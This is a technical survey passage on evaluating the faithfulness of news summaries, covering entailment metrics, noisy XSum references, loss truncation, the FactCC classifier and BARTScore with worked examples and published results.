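The entailment score is the probability, according to a BERT model, that the summary follows from the article. It correlated best with both judgments, even though the model was trained on pairs of single sentences, not documents. The question-answering metric also compares the summary with the article, but it had the weakest correlation of all. It generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. In one example, the summary said that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine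 had collapsed, and the answer from the article was also coal, so the question did not expose the circular explanation.

Maynez and colleagues point out that entailment is also easy to game, because an article always entails its own first sentence. They recommend using it with a reference-based metric such as ROUGE. When they used entailment to choose among the four systems' outputs for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, although some loss was likely because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores.

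Later systems produced a reversal more like the one on WikiBio. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowd workers rate summaries from large language models and older summarisers. The system-level Kendall correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness was −0.27 on XSum and 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail, a dataset whose references are the bullet points that accompany news stories. The workers judged 84% of the CNN/DailyMail references faithful, but only 37% of those in XSum. XSum's references are fairly coherent, though, and ROUGE-L's correlation with coherence there was 0.71, so ROUGE can reward a quality only if the references have it.

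### Why training copies the noise

Most summarisers learn by minimising cross-entropy, also called log loss. For a source x and a reference of words y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

Loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the next word of the reference, given the source and the words before it. The formula treats every reference word as correct, whether or not the source supports it.

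Suppose that ten articles report a rugby player's new contract without saying when it ends. Six references stop after "contract", and four continue with "until 2018". A cautious model gives the full stop a probability of 0.99 and "until" a probability of 0.01. With natural logarithms, its average loss on that next word is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 4.61 = 1.85

A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a much lower loss:

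0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.67

Training therefore pushes the cautious model towards adding an end date in 40% of such cases, and it then has to guess the year. If six of the ten references had continued with "until", a system that always picks the most probable word would add a date every time. A model also cannot rule such words out, because giving zero probability to a single reference makes the total loss infinite, as Kang and Hashimoto (2020) point out in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*.

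In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) tracked this process by saving copies of a model during training. In one XSum example, the model learned a word supported by the article early in training and an unsupported word late. According to an automatic detector, the share of outputs with errors rose gradually during training on XSum. ROUGE-1 also rose, from 41.9 a tenth of the way through training to 44.7 at the end. Anyone using ROUGE to decide when to stop would therefore have continued training while the summaries became less faithful.

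Examples in the prompt can lead a large language model to add unsupported details, even without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. With no examples, 97% of its XSum summaries were faithful, but only 77% were after they added five XSum articles and their reference summaries to the prompt. On CNN/DailyMail, five examples from that dataset barely changed the share of faithful summaries (99% to 98%), so the quality of the references seems to matter more than the presence of examples.

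### Dropping the noisy examples

Kang and Hashimoto's remedy, *loss truncation*, relies on noisy references being harder to predict. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, and found that 35% required facts that weren't in the source. Those headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Loss truncation trains a model on everything at first, then ignores the examples with the highest losses (60% of all examples in the main experiment).

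Kang and Hashimoto combined truncation with a filter that sampled many headlines and kept only those to which the model assigned the highest probability. Crowd workers then rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The filtered headlines averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with a standard search method and 3.63 for the human-written headlines. It is unclear how much of this gain came from truncation alone. In a separate test, the truncated model had a ROUGE-L of 23.2, hardly better than the comparison methods' 22.8. Kang and Hashimoto expected this because ROUGE also rewards imitating the invalid references.

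On XSum, loss truncation achieves much less. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) compares it with a method that skips individual words during training if a detector flags them as unsupported. Human judges accepted 37.4% of summaries from the ordinary model, 39.1% from loss truncation and 46.5% from the word-skipping method. The human evaluation covered only 50 articles, but the detector's results on the full test set show the same pattern.

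Loss truncation struggles because clean and noisy XSum references have similar losses. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, measured averages of 0.043 and 0.049 after one pass through the data, which are too close for a single cut-off to separate. Goyal and colleagues suggest that three or four wrong words in a 20-word summary barely change its average loss. When they dropped individual words with high losses, the detector found fewer errors.

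Their example is a reference that mentions the rugby player Jack Lam's "two-year contract" until 2018, when the source gives only his surname. The method drops "Jack", "two" and "2018" but keeps "year", which is easy to guess after "two". This suggests that loss-based filters are better at removing the unpredictable noise described in the WikiBio section than predictable noise. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) adds that dropping too many examples makes training inefficient and leads models to copy more from the source.

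### Unsupported but true

The main objection to scoring against the source is that an unsupported statement may be both true and useful. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, describe an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker" and a system's summary that calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The addition is correct and helps a reader who doesn't know the name. The journalist's reference often adds such background, so it seems unreasonable to penalise a system for doing the same.

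How often this defence applies depends on what one counts. In Maynez and colleagues' study, between 3% and 11% of each system's hallucinated summaries were true. Cao and colleagues instead counted individual names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, a more recent pretrained model. Of these 2,838 items, 862 were unsupported by the article. About half of the unsupported items (441) were true, and the other 421 were either false or impossible to verify.

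These results are less contradictory than they look. One false detail makes a whole summary false, even if it also contains three true additions. Maynez and colleagues also required all three annotators to agree that a summary was true, and BART probably encoded more world knowledge than the older systems they tested. Still, even by the more favourable count, almost half of the additions are false.

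The best reply to the objection is that faithfulness and factuality are separate questions. A metric that marks "Jean-Claude" as unsupported measures faithfulness correctly. Whether to allow the addition depends on what the summary is for. Someone who needs to know what a document says will want it left out, while a newspaper reader may welcome it.

Cao and colleagues built one classifier to detect hallucinations and another to judge factuality. Both use an item's probability with and without the article, much like Filippova's method for tables, and whether the item appears in the article. The first was barely more accurate than only checking whether the item's words appear in the article (93.1% to 92.9%), but the second was much more accurate than the same check (91.0% to 81.3%). The two tasks therefore seem to need different measures.

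The objection also gives little support to ROUGE, which correlates even less with factuality than with faithfulness. ROUGE rewards a true addition only if the journalist made the same one. Besides, the journalist knew Goldsmith's first name, while the system that wrote "Nigel" had learned to add a first name without learning which one was correct.

### What happened to the references

Some researchers have tried to clean XSum. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, uses a version filtered by a classifier to remove unfaithful pairs, though it still scores outputs with ROUGE-2. Guo and colleagues scored the references with three source-based metrics, including BARTScore, and discarded the lowest quarter on each. This left 118,427 of the 204,045 training pairs. A model trained on them scored better on all three metrics than one trained on the full set, and its ROUGE-2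 score was only slightly lower (21.5 compared with 21.8). However, Guo and colleagues used the same metrics to select the data and to evaluate the model, and no people checked the summaries.

The cleaned set is probably still very noisy. It keeps 58% of the pairs, but Maynez and colleagues found only 23% of references faithful. If the training set resembles their sample, at least 60% of the remaining references contain a hallucination, even if the filter kept every faithful one. Flores and Cohan also found that filtering had a limited effect. They removed every pair whose reference contained an unsupported name, date or number, which was 46% of the training data, but the share of outputs with such an item fell only from 76.9% to 69.3%.

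Replacing the references with newly written summaries works better but costs more. Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers and let them read the whole article, including the opening sentence that XSum removes. Judges found 93% of a sample of the new summaries faithful. On 50 XSum articles, ROUGE-L agreed much better with judged faithfulness with these summaries as references. At the $4 per article the writers earned, one new reference per article would cost about $45,000 for XSum's test set and over $800,000 for its training set. *XL-Sum* (2021) instead uses the bold summary paragraph of BBC articles, but Guo and colleagues found its references hardly more consistent with their sources than XSum's.

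Other researchers keep XSum's articles but no longer rely on its reference summaries. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several groups that had people judge summaries against the source instead of assuming that the reference was perfect. But the references are still used. *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) builds a Hindi summarisation dataset from XSum, so unsupported details in the references can carry over into Hindi.

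Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, acknowledge that many new words in a reference can signal hallucination, which they call "positive hallucination" when it is beneficial. Yet they judge how risky a summary is by comparing its share of new material with that of its reference. On XSum, they rate Pegasus, a summariser trained on the dataset, as low risk because it adds about as much new material as the journalists who wrote the references. Zhang and colleagues' judges had found only 57% of Pegasus's XSum summaries faithful.

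## FactCC: a classifier trained on deliberately corrupted sentences

FactCC (short for "factual consistency checking") is a classifier that takes a news article and one sentence of a summary and predicts, without using a reference, whether the article supports the sentence. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They call a summary factually consistent if the source entails every statement in it, so a consistent summary is also faithful in the sense used here.

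FactCC learned to compare a sentence with a whole article, unlike the entailment model in the XSum study. This is useful because the support for one sentence may come from several parts of the article, and a pronoun may only make sense with an earlier sentence.

No training data existed for this task, and crowd workers disagreed too much for their labels to be reliable. The researchers therefore wrote a program that makes labelled examples from the articles.

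### How one sentence becomes several examples

The program imitates mistakes that the researchers had seen in real summaries, mostly wrong names, numbers and pronouns. Here is an invented example. An article reports that Anna Reed has sold a house in Clayton, and it also mentions the buyer, Tom Hale, and the $650,000 that Reed once paid. The program works in four steps:

1. It picks a sentence from the article at random and stores it as a consistent claim.
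2. It translates the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English. This usually changes the wording but not the meaning, so the result is also a consistent claim.
3. It corrupts the consistent claims by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not". It stores the results as inconsistent claims.
4. It adds noise by duplicating or deleting random words. The label stays the same, so that the classifier learns to tolerate clumsy output.

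| Change | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anna Reed has sold her townhouse in Clayton for $900,000. | consistent |
| Back-translation | Anna Reed sold her terraced house in Clayton for $900,000. | consistent |
| Name swap | Tom Hale has sold her townhouse in Clayton for $900,000. | inconsistent |
| Number swap | Anna Reed has sold her townhouse in Clayton for $650,000. | inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | Anna Reed has sold his townhouse in Clayton for $900,000. | inconsistent |
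| Negation | Anna Reed has not sold her townhouse in Clayton for $900,000. | inconsistent |
| Noise | Anna Reed has has sold her townhouse in Clayton for $900,000. | consistent |

The program produced 1,003,355 examples from the CNN/DailyMail articles, 50.2% of them inconsistent. Every claim starts as a sentence from the source article, so noisy references can't affect FactCC's training.

The labels can still be wrong. Back-translation sometimes changes the meaning, and the noise step could delete a "not". Some corruptions are also too easy to spot. The program groups people, places and institutions together, so in one of the paper's examples it replaces the name of a football coach, Guy Luzon, with "Bordeaux". A classifier could learn to reject such a sentence without using the article.

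### The classifier and its scores

FactCC is a version of BERT with 110 million parameters. Its input is the article followed by the claim. A final layer turns BERT's representation of the pair into two numbers, z₁ for "consistent" and z₂ for "inconsistent", and a standard formula converts them into a probability:

P(consistent) = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂))

FactCC assigns whichever label has the higher probability. For tuning and testing, the researchers used real errors instead of synthetic ones. They split the output of ten summarisers into sentences and labelled these by hand, leaving out unreadable ones. They used 931 sentences to choose the best saved copy of the model and 503 to test it.

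This design gives a label for one sentence, but users of a metric usually want a score for a whole text or system. There are several ways to get one. Suppose that a summary has three sentences and FactCC gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 of being consistent:

| Rule for scoring the summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Average probability of "consistent" | 0.53 |
| Share of sentences labelled consistent | 0.67 |
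| Lowest probability of "consistent" | 0.10 |
| Average probability of whichever label FactCC chose | 0.80 |

A text is faithful only if all its sentences are, which is a reason to use the lowest sentence probability. The averages better measure how much of a text is faithful. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) use both approaches with human labels in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. They average sentence labels to score each summary from 0 to 1, but they count a summary as incorrect if at least one of its sentences is.

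The last rule in the table can mislead. FactCC's original script saved only labels, so Repro, which repackages FactCC as *Kryściński et al. (2019)*, modifies it to save probabilities too. The score is the probability of whichever label the classifier chose, so 0.9 can mean that a sentence is very probably wrong. Averaging these scores measures the classifier's confidence, not the text's faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, users first have to replace each inconsistent sentence's score with 1 minus that score.

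Other users change the input or the model. The example code in manueldeprada's *FactCC factuality prediction model*, a newer implementation, enters a whole summary as a single claim, although FactCC was trained on single sentences. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports scores from its own trained version of FactCC. FactCC scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same model, split the text the same way and combined the results by the same rule.

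### The original tests

Kryściński and colleagues compared FactCC with BERT models trained on two existing datasets, MNLI (sentence pairs labelled for entailment) and FEVER (claims for fact-checking). The conference version of the paper, published under the same title (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2020), reports different scores from the earlier version. FactCCX is a version of FactCC that also highlights evidence.

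| Model | Balanced accuracy, 2019 | F1, 2019 | Balanced accuracy, 2020 | F1, 2020 | Balanced accuracy on XSum, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT + MNLI | 51.51% | 0.09 | 51.39% | 0.86 | 59.92% |
| BERT + FEVER | 52.07% | 0.09 | 52.07% | 0.88 | 55.23% |
| FactCC | 74.15% | 0.51 | 72.65% | 0.86 | 54.11% |
| FactCCX | 72.88% | 0.50 | 72.88% | 0.87 | 53.05% |

On CNN/DailyMail, FactCC is clearly better than the other two models, which are barely better than chance. Its balanced accuracy drops slightly between versions, possibly because of corrections to the data. Kryściński and colleagues write in their code repository that they fixed some misaligned test examples and recomputed the results.

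The paper doesn't give the counts behind FactCC's 2019 scores, but both scores fit a test set with 62 inconsistent and 441 consistent sentences. FactCC would then have flagged 36 of the 62 inconsistent sentences (58%) and accepted 398 of the 441 consistent ones (90%), for an average of 74%. It would also have flagged 43 consistent sentences, so more than half of its 79 warnings would have been false alarms. The warnings are still useful for finding sentences to check by hand, but a single warning is weak evidence of a hallucination.

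The F1 scores from 2020 are much higher, probably because they are actually plain accuracy, the share of all sentences classified correctly. The MNLI model's F1 rose from 0.09 to 0.86 while its balanced accuracy hardly changed. The code that manueldeprada provides for reproducing the results also computes a variant of F1 that equals plain accuracy here. By this measure, a classifier that labeled every sentence consistent would score about 0.88, slightly more than FactCC.

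The comparison may also be a little unfair to MNLI and FEVER. The researchers removed all neutral examples, in which the first text neither supports nor contradicts the second. A source has this same relation to an extrinsic hallucination, so the comparison models had no examples of it in this training.

On XSum, where summaries stray much further from the article's wording, the ranking reverses and FactCC does worse than the classifiers trained on MNLI and FEVER. Kryściński and colleagues expected this because people wrote the claims in those two datasets in their own words, while FactCC's training claims each paraphrase a single sentence.

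In another test, each model received a sentence from an article along with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and had to score the correct one higher. FactCC got 30.0% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 32.1% for the MNLI model and 50% for guessing. FactCC's lead over the MNLI model is small, about eight of the 373 pairs that Goyal and Durrett (2020) report for the test set in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*.

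Goyal and Durrett also tried a simple rule on the same test. It scores a summary sentence by the share of its grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its subject, that also appear in the source sentence. The rule got 25.2% of pairs wrong, fewer than FactCC, which was trained on a million synthetic examples. People got 16.1% wrong.

### Highlighting the evidence

The program that creates the training data also records where each claim came from and which words it changed. FactCCX is trained on these records to highlight the supporting passage in the article and the suspicious words in the claim. In one example, the article had Angela Moore reporting that the musician B.B. King was back home resting, but a summariser wrote that Moore was the one resting at home. FactCCX correctly classified the sentence as inconsistent with the article.

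In a study with 100 summary sentences and three annotators for each, 92% of responses rated the highlights in the article at least somewhat helpful, and 81% rated the highlights in the claim that way. Annotators took an average of 178 seconds per sentence with highlights and 225 seconds without them. Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.25 with highlights and 0.16 without, which is low in both cases. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the annotators were more accurate, since people who see the same highlights may make the same mistakes.

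### Correct sentences in new words

In FactCC's training data, each claim labeled consistent is either a sentence copied from the article or a back-translation of one. These examples don't cover summaries that combine facts from several sentences, as good summaries often do. Kryściński and colleagues found that FactCC has trouble with such summaries, especially when the supporting passages are far apart.

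Two of the published false alarms show the problem. In both, FactCC rejected a summary sentence that the article supported. The first sentence stated that the television series "The Dukes of Hazzard" ran from 1979 to 1985, but the article gives the two years in different sentences. The second used the word "baseless" for allegations that a lawyer had called "completely unsubstantiated" in defending his client.

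Goyal and Durrett measured a more extreme case of this weakness. They trained a model to classify individual grammatical links, using sentences in which a program had swapped words at random. It classified 98.5% of links correctly in new sentences with the same kind of swaps, but only 29.6% in correct paraphrases that used synonyms, where it wrongly rejected the rest. FactCC should do better because its training data includes back-translations, which the word-swapping data lacked. Adding synonym examples to another of Goyal and Durrett's training sets raised accuracy on the paraphrases from 82.9% to 96.0%, so more varied positive examples seem able to fix this weakness. A linearised graph is a harder case because it has no sentences for a fluent description to copy.

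### Errors that the program doesn't make

FactCC's training has no examples of a typical extrinsic hallucination, such as the Clayton townhouse's spa bath, and this gap matters even more for noisy references. When the program swaps a name or number, it takes the replacement from the same article, and the other corruptions only change a pronoun or a negation, so none of them adds a new fact. FactCC may still reject added facts because they are unlike its consistent examples, but it has not learned to recognise them directly.

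Some of the errors that FactCC missed fit this explanation. It accepted a summary stating that a motorcyclist killed in a crash "has been named", although police had released no further details about him. It accepted another that attributed an invented quotation to the tennis player Nick Kyrgios. It also accepted a sentence in which North Korea accused Mexico of "using" a cargo ship, where the article had "illegally holding". The program never swaps one verb for another, so this error was also absent from training.

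Kryściński and colleagues report that most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people notice easily but which are hard to produce with simple rules. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, argue more broadly that rules can't imitate every type of error, and that sentences from a document, corrupted or not, differ from those that summarisers write.

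How much this matters depends on the dataset. Pagnoni and colleagues had people label errors in 2,250 summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, the most common errors were wrong entities and pronouns or other referring words that were wrong or unclear. FactCC's swaps imitate the entity errors fairly well. On XSum, the most common errors were statements that weren't in the article, followed by wrong entities.

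### Synthetic and real errors

The best evidence for this mismatch comes from *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, a later paper by Goyal and Durrett. They trained classifiers on two kinds of synthetic errors. One kind used FactCC's corruptions. The other used the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, on the assumption that poor paraphrases contain errors more like those of a real summariser. The table gives the balanced accuracy of a sentence classifier similar to FactCC:

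| Training errors | Dataset | New synthetic examples | Real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's corruptions | CNN/DailyMail | 96.4% | 72.3% |
| Poor paraphrases | CNN/DailyMail | 91.2% | 64.4% |
| FactCC's corruptions | XSum | 96.1% | 50.9% |
| Poor paraphrases | XSum | 97.9% | 54.2% |

The classifiers learned to detect synthetic errors almost perfectly, but this helped little with real ones. On XSum, they did barely better than chance. More examples of the same kind probably wouldn't help much either. Goyal and Durrett used only 50,000 of FactCC's training examples for CNN/DailyMail, about a twentieth of the full set, and came within two percentage points of the original model.

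Noisy references may have contributed to the poor results on XSum. Goyal and Durrett seem to have built their synthetic data from XSum's reference summaries and treated those summaries as correct, although most contain hallucinations. A classifier trained this way would learn to accept unsupported details. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the original FactCC was trained only on CNN/DailyMail articles and still scored just 54% on XSum.

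FactCC's performance on real errors also fluctuated a lot during training, even while its performance on synthetic errors steadily improved. A high score on synthetic data is therefore a poor guide to when training should stop, so the 931 hand-labelled sentences are important to FactCC despite their small number.

Real errors were much better training data. Trained on only 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues' annotators, the sentence classifier reached 65.6%. A model that also learned which words the annotators had marked reached 78.7%. However, the best model trained on these labels scored only 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, where summarisers rarely add new facts and more often garble sentences while shortening or merging them. Training on human labels therefore works only if the labelled errors resemble those the metric has to find.

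### Long articles and isolated sentences

BERT can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and this limit covers the article and claim together. The average CNN/DailyMail article has more than 600 words. When the input is too long, manueldeprada's implementation keeps the whole claim and cuts off the end of the article. A summary sentence supported only by the missing part will then look like a hallucination. This is less common with news articles because they tend to put the main points first, but truncation is a serious limitation for longer documents.

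Truncating articles could also corrupt the training data. The program picks sentences from anywhere in an article, so some claims labelled consistent come from the part that was cut, unless the researchers removed those examples. Training on them would teach the classifier to accept claims that the text it receives doesn't support.

Checking sentences one at a time causes a different problem. Suppose an article reports that Reed sold the house and Hale bought it, and a summary reads "Hale bought the house. She sold it for $900,000." FactCC receives the second sentence without the first, so it can't detect that "she" is unclear. The 2019 paper acknowledges that FactCC doesn't handle wrong references or conflicting times across summary sentences. This weakness became more important as summarisers improved. Pagnoni and colleagues found that newer pretrained summarisers made fewer errors within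 single sentences, and that errors in linking sentences made up a larger share of their mistakes.

### Newer training data

Later researchers tried to make the training data more realistic. *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained a classifier on the actual output of text generators. It combined the scores of several existing metrics to estimate whether each text was faithful, and used these estimates as labels instead of human judgments. It kept only the examples with the most confident estimates, but errors shared by all the metrics could still end up in the labels.

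*PrefixNLI* (2025) describes a detector for unfinished text, trained on two sets of summaries. Language models wrote the first set. Each summary was labeled as a whole, and GPT-4 then marked the hallucinated passages in the unfaithful ones. GPT-4 also wrote the second set, deliberately including subtle hallucinations. These errors are synthetic, like FactCC's, but a language model can invent a plausible detail or change a verb, which FactCC's program could not.

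## BARTScore: the probability of the output given the source

BARTScore uses BART, a pretrained model that generates one text from another, to measure how probable a text is. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) argues that a good output should be easy to generate from its source or its reference. Unlike FactCC, BARTScore needs no examples labelled faithful or unfaithful.

BART first encodes the whole input. It then writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. BARTScore uses these probabilities without generating anything. It feeds the finished text to the model token by token and records the probability of each one:

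BARTScore(y | x) = (1/m) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input to BART, y is the text being scored, and m is the number of tokens in y. The score is the training loss from the XSum section, negated and divided by m. An output scores high if it would have had a low loss as a training reference.

### What a score of −3.2 means

Published formulas differ on whether BARTScore is a sum or an average. Yuan and colleagues' main formula is a weighted sum with equal weights, and *DiffScore* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a sum. The released code, *bart_score.py*, divides the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, so its scores are averages.

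The logarithms are natural, so a score of −3.2 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is e^(−3.2), or about 4%. Individual tokens can be far above or below this mean. The highest possible score is 0, but no particular score separates faithful texts from unfaithful ones.

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2022) report log-probabilities for single tokens in *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis*. Their reference is "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday", and the output begins with "Jerry" instead of "Mike". "Jerry" has a log-probability of −15.90, and correcting the name raises the score of the whole sentence from −3.81 to −2.85. But the correct "Mike" still gets −4.44, only slightly better than the −4.82 of the incorrect "Friday". A low log-probability for one token is therefore weak evidence of an error.

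Their averages are correct only if they include two more tokens whose log-probabilities are close to zero, presumably the markers that BART's tokenizer adds at the start and end of a text. These tokens should slightly raise the scores of very short outputs.

### Four directions

BARTScore can run in several directions, and only one of them is reference-free:

| Direction | Yuan and colleagues' name | Uses a reference | Intended for |
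|---|---|---|---|
| Source → output | faithfulness | no | factual consistency, relevance, fluency, coherence |
| Reference → output | precision | yes | how well the output follows from the reference |
| Output → reference | recall | yes | how much of the reference the output covers |
| Average of precision and recall | F-score | yes | overlap in meaning |

Hallucinations in a reference can still distort the score in the directions that use one. Suppose a reference mentions a spa bath that isn't in the source. In the output → reference direction, BART has to predict "spa bath" from a faithful output that doesn't mention one, so the output scores lower, much as it does with ROUGE. In the reference → output direction, an output that hallucinates the same spa bath scores higher because the reference mentions it.

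Papers therefore need to state which direction they used. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), which describes a system for correcting false claims, calls BARTScore a reference-based metric and computes the probability of the evidence given the corrected claim. This measures how well the claim accounts for the evidence. A false addition to the claim might lower the score only slightly, because the metric scores only the tokens of the evidence.

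### Why likelihood is not entailment

Unlike an entailment model, which estimates whether a claim follows from a source, BARTScore estimates how likely BART is to produce the claim's exact wording given the source. That likelihood also depends on how common the words are.

An invented article reports that Xanthe Okonjo, an overseas investor, bought the townhouse in Clayton. One system writes "The buyer was Xanthe Okonjo." Another writes "The buyer was a local family." The table gives each token an invented probability, treating every word and full stop as one token and ignoring the markers.

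| Token | Output | Probability given the article | Probability without the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | both | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| buyer | both | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| was | both | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Xanthe | faithful | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| Okonjo | faithful | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| a | unfaithful | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| local | unfaithful | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| family | unfaithful | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| . | both | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With the probabilities given the article, the scores are

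Faithful: (−0.69 − 1.61 − 0.51 − 3.91 − 1.20 − 0.22) / 6 = −1.36  
Unfaithful: (−0.69 − 1.61 − 0.51 − 1.20 − 1.61 − 1.20 − 0.22) / 7 = −1.01

The false sentence scores higher because it uses ordinary words that often follow "the buyer was", while the correct name is rare. Adding the log-probabilities instead of averaging them gives the same order (−8.15 and −7.05). An entailment model that worked properly would accept the first sentence and reject the second.

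The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. A BART model trained on news summaries has learned to copy from the article, so it may well give a copied name a much higher probability.

*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) gives an example from translation. It uses Prism-src, which scores a translation by its average log-probability given the source, much like BARTScore's source → output direction. A German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad "Kater", which can mean either a hangover or a cat. The wrong translation "he has only one powerful cat" scores −0.4, higher than the correct human translation at −1.6. Deutsch, Dror and Roth produced the wrong translation by searching for one that Prism-src would score highly, so it is a deliberately hard case.

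Likelihood also differs from entailment because the probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to 1. If a source supports ten equally good sentences, their average probability can't exceed 10%, even though the source entails all of them. An unusual but accurate paraphrase can therefore score poorly.

### Subtracting what was likely anyway

One remedy is to measure how much the source raises the probability of the output. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) points out that a summary may score well just because it is likely in itself, even if it has little to do with the document. The paper subtracts the summary's log-probability without the document, which gives a quantity called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

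PMI = [log p(output | source) − log p(output)] / number of tokens

In the toy example, the average without the source article is −4.26 for the faithful sentence and −1.75 for the unfaithful one. Subtracting these from the averages with the article gives a PMI of 2.90 and 0.74, which correctly ranks the faithful sentence higher. The article makes "Xanthe" 2,000 times more likely but doesn't change the probability of "a".

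*Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (2021) uses a similar idea. Its example is a summariser that writes "green leaves" about a document on red maple leaves because the phrase was common in its training data. *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model* (2023) also compares probabilities with and without the source, and DiffScore proposes the same subtraction to separate faithfulness from fluency.

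There is some evidence from fact-checking that such contrasts help. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared how likely a claim was after a description of factual statements and after a description of non-factual ones. This comparison can cancel out effects shared by both conditions, such as word frequency. The average ROC AUC across eight languages was 0.689, compared with 0.644 for the claim's plain likelihood. But the study tested factuality without a source document, so it doesn't show how much PMI would improve a faithfulness metric.

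PMI can also be high for a false summary. If the article names both the buyer and the seller, a summary that calls the seller the buyer contains a rare name that the article makes much more likely, and this raises its PMI. Subtraction removes the advantage of common words, but it doesn't test whether the output has the right person in the right role.

### The original tests

Yuan and colleagues tested plain BART and several variants. They fine-tuned one on CNN/DailyMail summaries and another on those summaries plus 30,000 examples from a paraphrase collection. For a third, they added phrases such as "in short" before the output and averaged the scores over 70 phrases. BARTScore beat the existing metrics in 16 of 22 settings.

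Three of the datasets measure faithfulness directly. Rank19 is the set of 373 sentence pairs of which FactCC put 30.0% in the wrong order. The other two, both called QAGS, contain 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 239 of XSum articles, with human judgments of correctness. QAGS is also the name of a question-answering metric like the one in the XSum study. All BARTScore results here use the source → output direction, and the QAGS columns give Pearson correlations.

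| Metric | Rank19 accuracy | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.630 | 0.459 | 0.097 |
| FactCC | 0.700 | – | – |
| QAGS | 0.721 | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| BARTScore, no fine-tuning | 0.684 | 0.661 | 0.009 |
| BARTScore, CNN/DailyMail | 0.836 | 0.735 | 0.184 |
| BARTScore, CNN/DailyMail and paraphrases | 0.788 | 0.680 | 0.074 |
| BARTScore, CNN/DailyMail and added phrases | 0.796 | 0.719 | 0.094 |
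| People | 0.839 | – | – |

On Rank19, the best version of BARTScore ordered 312 pairs correctly, 51 more than FactCC and only one fewer than people did. That is impressive for a metric trained without labelled errors. But the task suits it, because both sentences in a pair share the same source, and the metric only has to score one higher than the other, not decide whether a single sentence is faithful.

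BARTScore does much worse on XSum, where its correlation with human judgments is 0.184, compared with 0.735 on CNN/DailyMail. Its scores account for about 3% of the variation in those judgments on XSum and 54% on CNN/DailyMail. Without fine-tuning, BARTScore is useless on XSum. The other metrics also did poorly there, so the dataset is probably part of the reason, but BARTScore was hardly better than QAGS.

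Copying may explain some of the difference. CNN/DailyMail summaries tend to stay close to the article, and a copied passage is both likely under the model and faithful. XSum summaries use more new words, and it is much harder to tell a good paraphrase from an invention by its likelihood.

BARTScore still performs fairly well. When Lai and colleagues repeated its test suite in 2026, BARTScore averaged 0.519 on 12 summarisation measures, compared with 0.544 for the fine-tuned version of DiffScore. DiffScore uses LLaDA, a much larger model that can use the words on both sides of a token. Lai and colleagues argue that BARTScore's scores for the first tokens of a text are unreliable because the model has little context for them. This may be one reason "Mike" scored so badly at the start of a sentence.

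### Data-to-text

For data-to-text, Yuan and colleagues used the F-score version of BARTScore, which compares the output with human-written references and doesn't use the source data. They chose it for a fair comparison with earlier metrics. They used the source → output direction only for summarisation, where both texts are natural language. The good data-to-text results therefore don't show that BARTScore can compare a text with a graph or table.

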